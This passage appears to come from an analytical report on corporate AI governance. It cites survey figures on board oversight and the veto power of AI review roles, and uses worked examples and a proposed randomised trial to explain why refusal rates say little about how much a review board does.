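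ISS's *Mind the Governance Gap* (2026) looked only for disclosed oversight by the board of directors, and found it at 245 of 3,048 American companies (8%). EY, a consultancy that sells advice on AI governance, surveyed senior executives. In technology, media and telecoms, 74% said their company had a committee to oversee its AI principles, compared with 61% in other industries. Many companies may have committees they don't disclose, but executives also have reason to give a consultancy a flattering answer.

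None of these figures measure whether the committee can stop anything. *Where Are the AI Governance Roles?* (Frimpong and Botchey, 2026) has the most useful numbers on power, from a survey of 351 organisations. Its regional figures imply that 93 of the 351 (26%) had an AI governance committee. Frimpong and Botchey also asked how much authority each organisation's most senior AI governance role had.

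| Authority of the most senior role | Organisations | Share of the 285 that answered |
|---|---|---|
| Can approve or veto AI systems | 58 | 20% |
| Advises, with some influence | 113 | 40% |
| Handles only documents and compliance | 56 | 20% |
| Symbolic | 39 | 14% |
| Respondent not sure | 19 | 7% |

A "role" in this survey could be a single executive, so the share of organisations whose review board has a veto may be well below 20%. Frimpong and Botchey also sought out organisations that visibly used AI or were hiring people to govern it, and encouraged respondents to pass the survey on. Companies in general probably give their reviewers less power than those surveyed do.

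Even a formal power to stop a system may be hard to use. In ISACA's *AI Pulse Poll Reveals Rampant Uncertainty on Enterprise Landscape* (2026), 56% of respondents did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO found that only 2.7% of companies publicly report a formal register of their AI models. Without a register, a company will struggle to count the systems its review board has missed.

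### Why refusal rates are hard to read

Comparing companies whose review boards have a veto with companies whose boards don't can be misleading, because the two groups may differ in other ways. Suppose cautious companies have two serious incidents a year and careless ones have six, whatever their review boards do. If only the cautious companies grant a veto, it will appear to prevent two thirds of incidents even though it has no effect. The comparison can also make a veto look less effective than it is, because a company may create a strong board after a scandal or because its products are unusually dangerous.

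Projects that developers drop before review also leave no trace. Nishi and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Of the 1,857 flagged papers that ICLR rejected or authors withdrew, they could confidently match only 446 with a later version. If authors had abandoned a tenth of the other 1,411 because of the ethics flag, the share of projects that the flag changed or stopped would rise from 17% to 37%. Inside a company, an engineer may drop an idea after a short conversation because "the board would never approve it", and nobody will record that as an effect of review.

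A low refusal rate is therefore compatible with very different boards. Suppose developers plan 100 systems, 20 of them unsafe.

| | Weak board | Board that developers heed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe systems that developers fix before review | 0 | 18 |
| Unsafe systems that the board refuses | 2 | 2 |
| Refusal rate | 2% | 2% |
| Unsafe systems released | 18 | 0 |

OpenAI's committee formally requested two delays in about 20 months, but that count alone doesn't show how much influence it had. Stanford's grant panel refused no proposals but sent back 39% of them, so its refusal rate doesn't reflect most of its work. Acceptance rates are also hard to interpret. Meta acted on about three quarters of the Oversight Board's recommendations, but it might have made some of those changes anyway.

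An audit could distinguish the two boards in the example. Outside testers who examined 20 approved systems at random would find about four unsafe ones at the company with the weak board and none at the other. The history of refusals may also help. When developers learn what a board will reject, its refusals should start high and then fall, whereas a weak board's will be low from the start. A fall alone is weak evidence, though, because board members may have tired of arguing.

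A clean audit would not prove that review made the systems safe, since the developers might have been careful without it. A randomised trial could settle that, but it would be slow. If review halved the chance that a launch causes serious harm, from 5% to 2.5%, researchers would need about 900 launches with review and 900 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A company with 400 launches a year would take four and a half years to reach that number, and it could not responsibly leave its most dangerous systems unreviewed. It could more reasonably randomise the order in which its divisions adopt the charter, then compare how often their teams change a design before release. Design changes are much more common than serious failures, so a difference would show up sooner.
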